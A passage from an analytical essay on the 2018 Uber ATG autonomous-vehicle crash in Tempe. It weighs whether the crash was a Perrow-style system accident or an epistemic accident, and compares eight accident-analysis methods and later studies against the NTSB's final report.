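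The conflict over the brakes fits another of Perrow's themes, that safety devices can create new dangers. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. ATG's car had two braking systems that could not safely run together, so the company disabled one.

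The end of the sequence also looks like tight coupling. The ADS registered the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and its rules then required a fixed order of steps, starting with a one-second wait. The operator was the only buffer ATG had provided for that second.

### The case against

The case for a system accident is much weaker outside the prediction software. ATG had at least partly anticipated most of the interactions and was relying on the operator to deal with the consequences.

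| Interaction | Did ATG anticipate it? | Time available to interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing labels, erased history and missing goals | Apparently not | About 2.8 seconds for an attentive operator |
| Late recognition and restricted braking | Yes: it left such emergencies to the operator | Almost none once the ADS had registered the emergency |
| Conflict between ATG's and Volvo's brakes | Yes: it switched Volvo's off | Months |
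| Rare failures and fading attention | Partly: it tried to keep operators alert | Nearly five months after Vasquez began working alone |

The ADS had a protocol for emergencies, such as a pedestrian darting out from behind something. Herzberg was in plain view, but the software recognized the danger about as late as if she had been hidden. ATG also knew that attention could lapse, since it had operators hover their hands and feet over the controls partly to promote vigilance.

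If Miller's email was right about how often operators had to take control, it is not even certain that the software seldom failed.

Of Perrow's tests for a system accident, the crash most clearly fails the test of comprehension. At Three Mile Island, misleading readings led the operators to the wrong response. In Tempe, the right response was to brake, whatever was wrong with the software, and the reason to brake was visible through the windshield. Not knowing what the software would do might have made an attentive operator hesitate, but it would not have suggested a wrong response.

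Nor did the task require such tight coupling, because ATG could have tested at lower speeds. When the ADS registered the emergency, the car was 22.3 meters (73 feet) from Herzberg and going too fast to stop within ATG's limits. At 25 mph, or 11.2 meters per second, it would have covered about 13.4 meters during the 1.4 seconds in which its braking built up to 7 m/s². By then it would have slowed to 6.3 meters per second, and stopping from that speed takes:

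6.3² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 2.8 meters

The total is about 16 meters (53 feet), so the ADS could have stopped in time even if it had recognized the danger at the same distance. The situation would not have counted as an emergency, so the one-second wait would not have begun. This is true at any speed up to about 30 mph. A car doing 25 mph on Mill Avenue might have endangered the faster traffic behind it, but ATG could have tested on slower streets, as it did when it resumed testing.

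ATG also removed the software interaction within months, which suggests, though only weakly, that it was not an unavoidable part of automated driving. A flaw that is easy to fix once investigators have found it can still be very hard to find, and the repair does not show that the software had no other harmful interactions.

### An unforeseen interaction and a foreseeable accident

An accident in which someone crosses away from a crosswalk, the software misjudges them and the operator is looking elsewhere may have been foreseeable, even though probably nobody foresaw that the software would keep erasing the record of a pedestrian's movement each time it relabeled them. ATG knew about jaywalkers and about operators who used their phones. It also did not expect operators to intervene whenever the software misclassified something, so it evidently knew that misclassifications would happen. The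 NTSB wrote that midblock crossings "should be an anticipated safety risk" for anyone testing in a city.

Whether an accident seems foreseeable depends on how closely one describes it. Nobody predicts the exact sequence of events, but almost every accident is foreseeable in broad terms, since everyone knows that cars hit people. A sensible level of detail for Perrow's test is the one somebody would have needed to prevent the accident.

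The operators at Three Mile Island needed to know which failures had combined in order to choose the right action. To prevent the Tempe crash, ATG needed to know only that its software might misjudge a pedestrian while the operator was distracted. Volvo's AEB could have responded to Herzberg regardless of why the ADS had not. As Dulac and colleagues argue, engineers can prevent whole classes of accident without predicting every way one might happen.

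The software interaction may also have been foreseeable. Perrow wrote of interactions that designers *could not* have anticipated, whereas the record shows only that ATG's designers apparently did not anticipate this one. A reviewer could not realistically be expected to spot this combination of rules on paper, but testers could have found it without knowing which rules to combine. They could have sent one of ATG's motorized dummies across a dark track with a bicycle and checked whether the software predicted that it would enter the car's path. The NTSB mentions the dummies only as part of the operators' training. One trial might have missed the flaw if the software had happened to classify the dummy correctly, so testers would have had to vary the dummy, the bicycle and the lighting.

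### Whether ATG tried hard enough to be safe

In his later writing, Perrow put more weight on how hard people tried to prevent the accident. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) described a normal accident as one where "everyone tries very hard to play safe" but failures interact and cascade anyway. He denied that the 2011 disaster at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan was one. The utility had admitted that it ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis, trained its workers poorly and evaded regulations. Perrow wrote that complexity and coupling had aided the accident, but management failures had caused it.

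The Tempe crash does not meet this standard either, because ATG had no formal safety plan and seldom checked on its operators. Perrow also considered component failure accidents "vastly more frequent" than system accidents, which is a reason to classify a doubtful case as a component failure accident.

Taken literally, however, the standard would exclude Three Mile Island, the accident on which Perrow built his theory. In *Accidents, Normal* he wrote that people at all levels of the company running the plant did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. He was more alarmed that an accident might eventually have happened even if they had. A better test is therefore whether a well-run version of the same system would have had the accident anyway.

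Herzberg's death was probably not a system accident. Either Volvo's automatic emergency braking or an attentive operator would probably have saved her, and a careful company could have had both. A carefully run fleet might still have killed someone eventually through another combination of failures, but one crash is not enough to estimate how likely that was.

Poor management does not rule out an unanticipated interaction in the software. Perrow noted that production pressure leads to more small failures, which have more chances to combine. In his terms, the Tempe crash looks like a component failure accident, or an accident of poor management, in which the failed component contained such an interaction.

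### Other readings of software accidents

Published work that applies Perrow's theory to software is relevant to Tempe mainly as an analogy. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, discusses a Patriot missile defense system that failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991. The Patriot's computer had been running for a long time, and a timing error had made its tracking less precise. Technical specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they doubted that soldiers would run the computer for so long without restarting it. The study concludes that this was not a normal accident, despite the system's complexity and tight coupling, because people understood the cause and had a fix.

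By the same reasoning, the monitoring failure in Tempe was not normal in Perrow's sense. Researchers understood why people who supervise reliable machines stop paying attention, and ATG had removed a partial remedy, the second operator. The labeling problem is different because nobody appears to have understood it before the crash. The two cases also share a mistake, since the people responsible for each system relied on a convenient assumption about how its users would behave.

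*Machine Failing* criticizes normal accident theory for focusing on what happens after an organization starts using its software. It traces many military accidents to development, when contractors often get too little feedback from the people who will operate the system. ATG had less excuse for this problem than a military contractor, because its operators worked for the developer and could use the tablet to report odd behavior while the software was still changing.

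In a systems reading of the Tempe crash on the website Visual Expert, Green argues that hindsight and other biases lead investigators to blame the person closest to an accident, and concludes that some normal drivers would also have hit Herzberg. This is plausible, because some people need more than 2.8 seconds to notice something unexpected and brake. Green's reading supports Perrow's complaint that investigators are too quick to blame operators. But it shows only that the situation was difficult for a driver, and a system accident requires failures to combine in an unanticipated way.

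### Was it an epistemic accident?

An accident can also follow from a single mistaken belief that careful engineers had good reason to hold. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, calls this an "epistemic accident". He argues that such accidents are unavoidable even when they do not meet Perrow's definition of a system accident. This challenges Perrow's view that component failure accidents are preventable.

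Downer's example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot section of its fuselage over Hawaii in 1988. Boeing had divided the metal skin into small panels with straps between them to contain any tear, and engineers believed that fatigue cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to catch them. In one test, Boeing pressurized half a fuselage 150,000 times, representing twice the aircraft's intended life, without producing major cracks. But the test fuselage was new, properly bonded and kept in a dry laboratory, while the aircraft that failed was 19 years old, had imperfect bonding and flew in warm, salty air. Tiny cracks along a line of rivets suddenly joined into one too long for the straps to contain.

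Downer contrasts epistemic accidents with Perrow's normal ones. Three Mile Island was a normal accident. Its exact combination of faults might never happen again, and engineers learned little from it about valves or warning lights. An epistemic accident is likely to recur until engineers correct the mistaken belief behind it, and they learn something specific from it. Tempe looks more epistemic than normal. ATG's other XC90s used the same system, which could have given another person walking a bicycle a similar series of labels. ATG also learned a specific lesson, to keep an object's history when its label changes. Downer expects epistemic accidents to be more common in highly innovative systems, and ATG's car was one.

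Downer's category fits only if ATG's beliefs were reasonable, and some were much more reasonable than others. Its developers had reason to think that an object's history becomes unreliable when its class changes, and this belief comes closest to the kind of mistake Downer describes. But Boeing had tested its assumptions at length, and nothing published shows that ATG examined how often objects' classes changed or how those changes affected its predictions. ATG regularly reviewed recordings from the car's cameras as part of development, so it had material to start with.

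The decision not to have the software assign pedestrians a goal of crossing the road when they were away from crosswalks is harder to defend, because ATG's own training covered jaywalkers as a normal hazard. The least reasonable belief, which decades of research contradicted, was that one person could be the main protection in an emergency, shift after shift, with hardly anyone checking on them.

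Downer warns that signs of danger may become recognizable only after an accident, when engineers know how to interpret them. Before the Aloha flight, inspectors could see the cracks without knowing what they meant. This is a fair defence of the developers who wrote the rule about changing labels. It is a much weaker defence of the managers who relied on a lone operator, because they could understand what 18 phone violations meant without a new theory.

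## What do other methods of accident analysis find in the same crash?

Reason and Perrow offered theories of accidents but left analysts to decide what to look for. Other researchers have turned such theories into step-by-step methods, and some have applied them to the Tempe crash. Comparing their results helps show how much the causes an investigator finds depend on the method.

The largest comparison is *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, 2019), which applied eight methods to the Tempe crash. It was written for the RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity that needed a method for its trial of road crash investigation. Britain had national bodies to investigate air, sea and rail accidents but none for its roads, where about 1,700 people die each year. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues also published the comparison as a journal article under the same title. The analysis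 used the NTSB's preliminary report and news stories because the final report was still months away.

### The eight methods

| Method | How it works | Result for Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Works back from the accident through events joined by "and" or "or" | Three branches: Herzberg's crossing, the missing emergency brake, the operator's late response |
| Bow-Tie | Puts a hazardous event in the middle, with threats and defences on one side and recovery measures and consequences on the other | Six threats leading to "failure to detect pedestrian" |
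| STEP (Sequential Timed Event Plotting) | Draws a timeline with a row for each person or object | The order of events from the garage to the collision |
| HFACS (Human Factors Analysis and Classification Scheme) | Sorts failures into fixed categories on four levels | Twelve failures, from unsafe acts up to company management |
| AcciMap | Places decisions and events on levels from equipment up to government and links them with arrows | 39 factors involving 19 people, organizations and objects |
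| STAMP-CAST (a causal analysis based on systems theory) | Looks for missing or weak controls and feedback between levels | Control failures at every level |
| FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) | Maps a system's functions and asks how normal variations in them could combine | Seven of 13 functions went wrong |
| EAST-BL (Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork – Broken Links) | Maps networks of tasks, agents and information and looks for breaks in them | Failures in 9 of 16 tasks, 5 of 19 agents and 8 of 26 pieces of information |

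The fault tree contains the strongest causal claims. Every gate in it is an "and" gate, which means that an event happens only if all of its inputs do. Read literally, the tree implies that Herzberg would not have crossed there if she had been sober, or if the median had not looked like a path. The evidence cannot support that, and Stanton and colleagues are more cautious in their text, where they write that a combination of these factors "probably" explains the crossing.

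### What HFACS, AcciMap and STAMP-CAST brought out

HFACS turns Reason's model into a checklist. Its four levels are unsafe acts, the conditions that encourage them, supervision, and the wider organization. An HFACS analysis of the Tempe crash linked the operator's distraction to her supervisors, who had given her too many tasks, and to the company, which had not identified risky behavior in its test program. The analysis left out government and regulators because the standard version of HFACS stops at the company. Its table also lists failures without showing how one led to another.

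Analysts who must use fixed categories can end up claiming more than the evidence supports. HFACS classes violations as either "routine", meaning habitual, or "exceptional". Stanton and colleagues classed watching *The Voice* as routine, although they had no evidence about the operator's earlier drives. The 18 phone violations that the NTSB later reported make the label more plausible for ATG's operators as a group, but not for her.

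AcciMap covers factors much further from the car. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen developed it in the 1990s to show how decisions at every level of society contribute to an accident. The Tempe map includes the race to release the first fully autonomous vehicle, the economic growth that Arizona expected from testing, and the lack of international standards. Five of its boxes concern Uber's permit dispute with California, which helps explain why Uber was testing in Arizona but not why its car failed to stop.

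The map has surprisingly few boxes in the middle. It includes the decision to disable Volvo's brakes and the eight-hour shifts with one operator, but not how ATG supervised its operators or assessed risk, the failings that the NTSB later emphasized most.

Nancy Leveson, one of Reason's critics, developed STAMP-CAST, which treats an accident as a failure of control. In this view, each level of a system should limit what the level below can do and receive feedback about what is happening there. Applying the method to the crash drew attention to Volvo's role, since the company had let Uber switch off Volvo's safety system, and to the fact that the car did not warn the operator.

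Stanton and colleagues concluded from STAMP-CAST that the failures had to do "mainly with control rather than feedback". The NTSB's later findings undermine this, because they showed that ATG's supervisors were neglecting the cabin video, a clear failure of feedback. Outsiders could see in 2018 that Arizona had few rules, but they could not see this neglect, so the conclusion probably reflects the available sources more than the crash.

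### Why AcciMap won

Human factors specialists Stanton, Paul Salmon and Guy Walker rated the methods against four sets of criteria. The first was how many of six levels, from equipment to government policy, each method covered. AcciMap and STAMP-CAST covered all six, EAST-BL covered five, Bow-Tie covered three, and the others covered four.

The second set consisted of seven principles, or "tenets", from Rasmussen's work. Under these principles, accidents have many contributing factors, involve many actors, and arise from interactions between factors. They also involve weak coordination between levels, poor communication and feedback, behavior that drifts from safe to unsafe under pressure, and a combination of several triggers. AcciMap met six of the seven. Most of the other methods met five, while Bow-Tie met four and FRAM three.

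The AcciMap analysis missed the drift toward unsafe behavior because a static map does not show change over time. This is a weakness for this crash, since the map shows that operators worked alone but not that ATG had recently removed the second operator. Stanton and colleagues suggest adding diagrams of feedback loops to show such changes.

The other two sets covered scientific quality and ease of use. AcciMap came out best overall, and Stanton recommended it for the British project.

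This result is less impressive than it looks, because the six levels and the seven tenets come from Rasmussen, who also devised AcciMap. Half of the criteria therefore favored AcciMap from the start, and Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that its good score on the tenets is "no surprise". The three raters had also carried out the analyses themselves, and no independent group checked their scores. Self-interest does not seem to explain the outcome, though, because Stanton helped create EAST-BL, which the raters scored poorly for road accidents.

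AcciMap's lead was also narrow in places. Its ratings on the six practical criteria match STEP's, except that AcciMap is quicker to apply. The fault tree scored "high" and AcciMap "medium" for evidence of reliability (different analysts reach similar results) and validity (the method detects real causes). Stanton and colleagues call these arguably the most important scientific criteria, so a reader who gave them more weight could reasonably prefer the fault tree.

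### A check against the final report

Stanton published the first version in March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its final report. Readers can check the inferences in the eight analyses against the later evidence.

| Inference in the comparison | What the NTSB later documented |
|---|---|
| Uber had not properly analyzed human and technical risks | Confirmed: ATG had no formal safety plan and inadequate procedures for assessing risk |
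| The operator had too many tasks | Partly confirmed: working alone added tasks, but the NTSB blamed complacency for her long distraction |
| Long shifts contributed | No sign that she was tired |
| Training did not guard against phone use | Training covered the phone policy, but supervisors rarely checked |
| Uber disabled Volvo's brakes to avoid an erratic ride | The two companies' radars and braking commands could conflict |
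| Uber had no technical guidance for testing | Voluntary industry guidelines had existed since 2015 |
| The street was unlit | Five of the six nearby lamps were working |
| Herzberg may have missed the signs because they were small and unlit | The signs were 18 inches wide, and at least two faced the road, away from the median |

Stanton and colleagues were right to suspect the signs, but the problem may have been the direction the signs faced rather than the lighting. After the crash, the city added a second sign to each post so that people could see the warnings from the median as well as from the road. Someone already on the median may therefore have seen only the backs of the original signs.

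The NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, one of the main sources for the comparison, had already noted that there was lighting, so early publication does not explain the mistake about the street lamps. The mistake led to a recommendation to improve the lighting, which the later evidence does not support.

Several of the 21 recommendations held up well. Stanton and colleagues advised having two people in the car, leaving Volvo's emergency braking on and requiring permits for tests. ATG adopted the first two, and the NTSB asked Arizona for a system much like the third. The researchers also advised fencing off the median, and the city did something similar by replacing the median's brick path with rocks.

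But the list doesn't cover how the software predicts a person's path, when it should brake, or how supervisors should check on operators. The preliminary report described a series of changing labels, but not the rule that erased an object's history at each change. No other source had described that rule yet either, so none of the eight analyses could include it.

Stanton acknowledged that new facts might emerge but thought they were unlikely to affect the comparison of methods. This seems too confident, because the erased history would have been a good test of whether each method can represent several reasonable rules that combine badly, the kind of interaction FRAM is designed for.

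### Macrae's five sources of risk

*Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) draws on much more material. Carl Macrae, who studies risk at Nottingham University Business School, analyzed 48 documents: 18 from the NTSB investigation, seven from Uber and 23 press reports. Macrae labeled everything relevant in each document, grouped the labels, and compared the groups with existing theories, rather than starting with a diagram to fill in. Macrae found 24 patterns of failure in five domains.

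| Domain | Where the risk comes from | Example from Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | How the parts of a system depend on one another | Safety relied on an operator's constant attention |
| Organizational | Supervision, expertise and rules | ATG halved the number of operators in each car |
| Technological | What the machine can and cannot do | The software lost an object's history when its label changed |
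| Epistemic | Gaps in what people know and learn | Serious near misses reportedly waited days for review |
| Cultural | Shared values and assumptions | Managers reportedly focused on the number of miles driven |

The epistemic domain is the most useful addition. Macrae argues that a developer should test only as much as it can learn from, and quotes a manager's advice from shortly before the crash: "do not drive the cars more than is necessary". According to press reports, ATG had also neglected computer simulation and disbanded a team of drivers who tested the cars in difficult situations. An AcciMap could include these facts, but the method does not prompt an analyst to ask whether a company is learning from its tests.

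Macrae also found more evidence of commercial pressure than the NTSB reported. ATG reportedly aimed to launch a driverless taxi service by the end of 2018. In November 2017 it reportedly set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and within days its engineers removed emergency braking and swerving, though they soon restored the swerving. If this is accurate, passenger comfort influenced the braking rules about four months before the crash. But the account comes from press interviews with insiders, and it also gives a safety reason for the removal, which was to avoid surprising other drivers.

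The 24 patterns overlap, so they are not 24 separate causes. Macrae uses the one-second braking delay to illustrate structural, organizational and technological problems, and lists the removal of the second operator under organizational, epistemic and cultural risk. This repetition is not a mistake, since Macrae presents the domains as overlapping lenses, but readers can learn little from the number of patterns about how much each decision mattered.

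The framework also does not test whether a factor affected the outcome. Macrae says the delay let a minor disruption grow into a critical situation, but removing the delay alone would hardly have changed the speed of the impact. Macrae calls the framework provisional because it rests on one accident and some contested reporting.

### A railway model and the biases of designers

*From Nobel Prize(s) to Safety Risk Management* (Appicharla, 2025), a paper from the European safety and reliability conference ESREL, applies a method from the railways to the NTSB's final report. Its model combines Reason's Swiss cheese, Rasmussen's levels and the Management Oversight and Risk Tree, a long checklist for judging whether each safeguard was "less than adequate". An accident requires a harmful flow of energy, a vulnerable person and inadequate barriers between them. In Tempe, the energy was that of the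 moving car, the vulnerable person was Herzberg, and the inadequate barriers were the software, brakes and operator.

Appicharla draws nine lessons, most of which trace a failing to a bias in someone's judgment. For example, ATG's designers supposedly left the hardest task to the operator because they overlooked how badly people perform it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and others have shown that people often rely on mental shortcuts that lead to predictable errors. Appicharla adds such errors as an eighth tenet to Rasmussen's seven.

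Biases could help explain how capable engineers made poor decisions, but the paper offers little evidence that biases affected decisions at ATG. It infers what people were thinking from what they decided. An analyst could blame a bias for almost any decision that turned out badly, and a designer who understood the risk but lacked time or money could have made the same decision as a biased one.

Appicharla's best point is that the NTSB did not examine the machine-learning software that classified objects, or the data ATG used to train it. The NTSB did not explain why the labels kept changing. The training data may have included too few people walking bicycles, or the software may have combined its sensor data poorly. These problems would need different fixes, and keeping an object's history would not solve either of them.

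Appicharla also argues that the weaknesses seen in Tempe exist in the development of autonomous trains. The evidence is railway guidance and research papers that omit organizational factors or bias. These omissions are a reason to look more closely at railway projects, but they do not show that any of them is repeating ATG's mistakes.

### How far the method decides the cause

The eight-method comparison roughly separates the effect of the method from that of the evidence, because the same team used the same sources throughout. All eight analyses include the findings that the operator was not watching the road, emergency braking was unavailable, and Herzberg crossed away from a crosswalk. Seven include the software's trouble classifying her, and five include the lack of a warning to the operator. The analyses agree less on causes further from the car, and only AcciMap and STAMP-CAST include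 the lack of rules for testing.

Methods differ most in where the analysis stops. An AcciMap has a row for government, so the analyst has to consider it, while someone drawing a STEP timeline of a single evening will probably never get that far. A finding about regulators therefore depends heavily on the method, and its presence on an AcciMap does not show that regulation would have prevented the death.

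The analyst's choices affect the findings at least as much as the method does. Of the eight analyses, only the fault tree includes complacency, which became central to the NTSB's explanation. HFACS has a category for a person's mental state and STAMP-CAST has one for mistaken beliefs, but Stanton and colleagues used neither for complacency. The fault tree leaves out the misclassification, although it could easily have included it.

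These choices can also affect the remedies. The EAST-BL analysis lists the car's failure to monitor the operator's alertness, which ATG later addressed with a camera system. The recommendations omit this failure because they came from the AcciMap, which didn't include it.

Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the eight analyses rely on the same set of facts and can repeat the same errors. All eight mention the disabled emergency braking, but several wrongly say that ATG's software tried to activate Volvo's brakes and got no response. Mistakes also pass from one study to another. For example, Appicharla cites Stanton and colleagues for the mistaken claim that Uber had no technical guidance.

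Findings are most secure when studies with fuller evidence also support them. Macrae and Appicharla both had the NTSB's final report, and both include the operator's inattention and the missing emergency braking. They also agree with the NTSB that ATG lacked a proper system for managing risk, which the HFACS analysis had partly inferred from much less evidence. Herzberg's crossing remains part of the account, but the early analyses mostly treat it as her error, while Macrae treats it as a common hazard that ATG should have prepared for.

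Nobody has yet given the NTSB's final report to several independent teams for each method to see whether teams using the same method agree. That test would settle how much the method matters. Stanton and colleagues themselves call for studies of AcciMap's reliability, because it leaves the choice of actors to the analyst.
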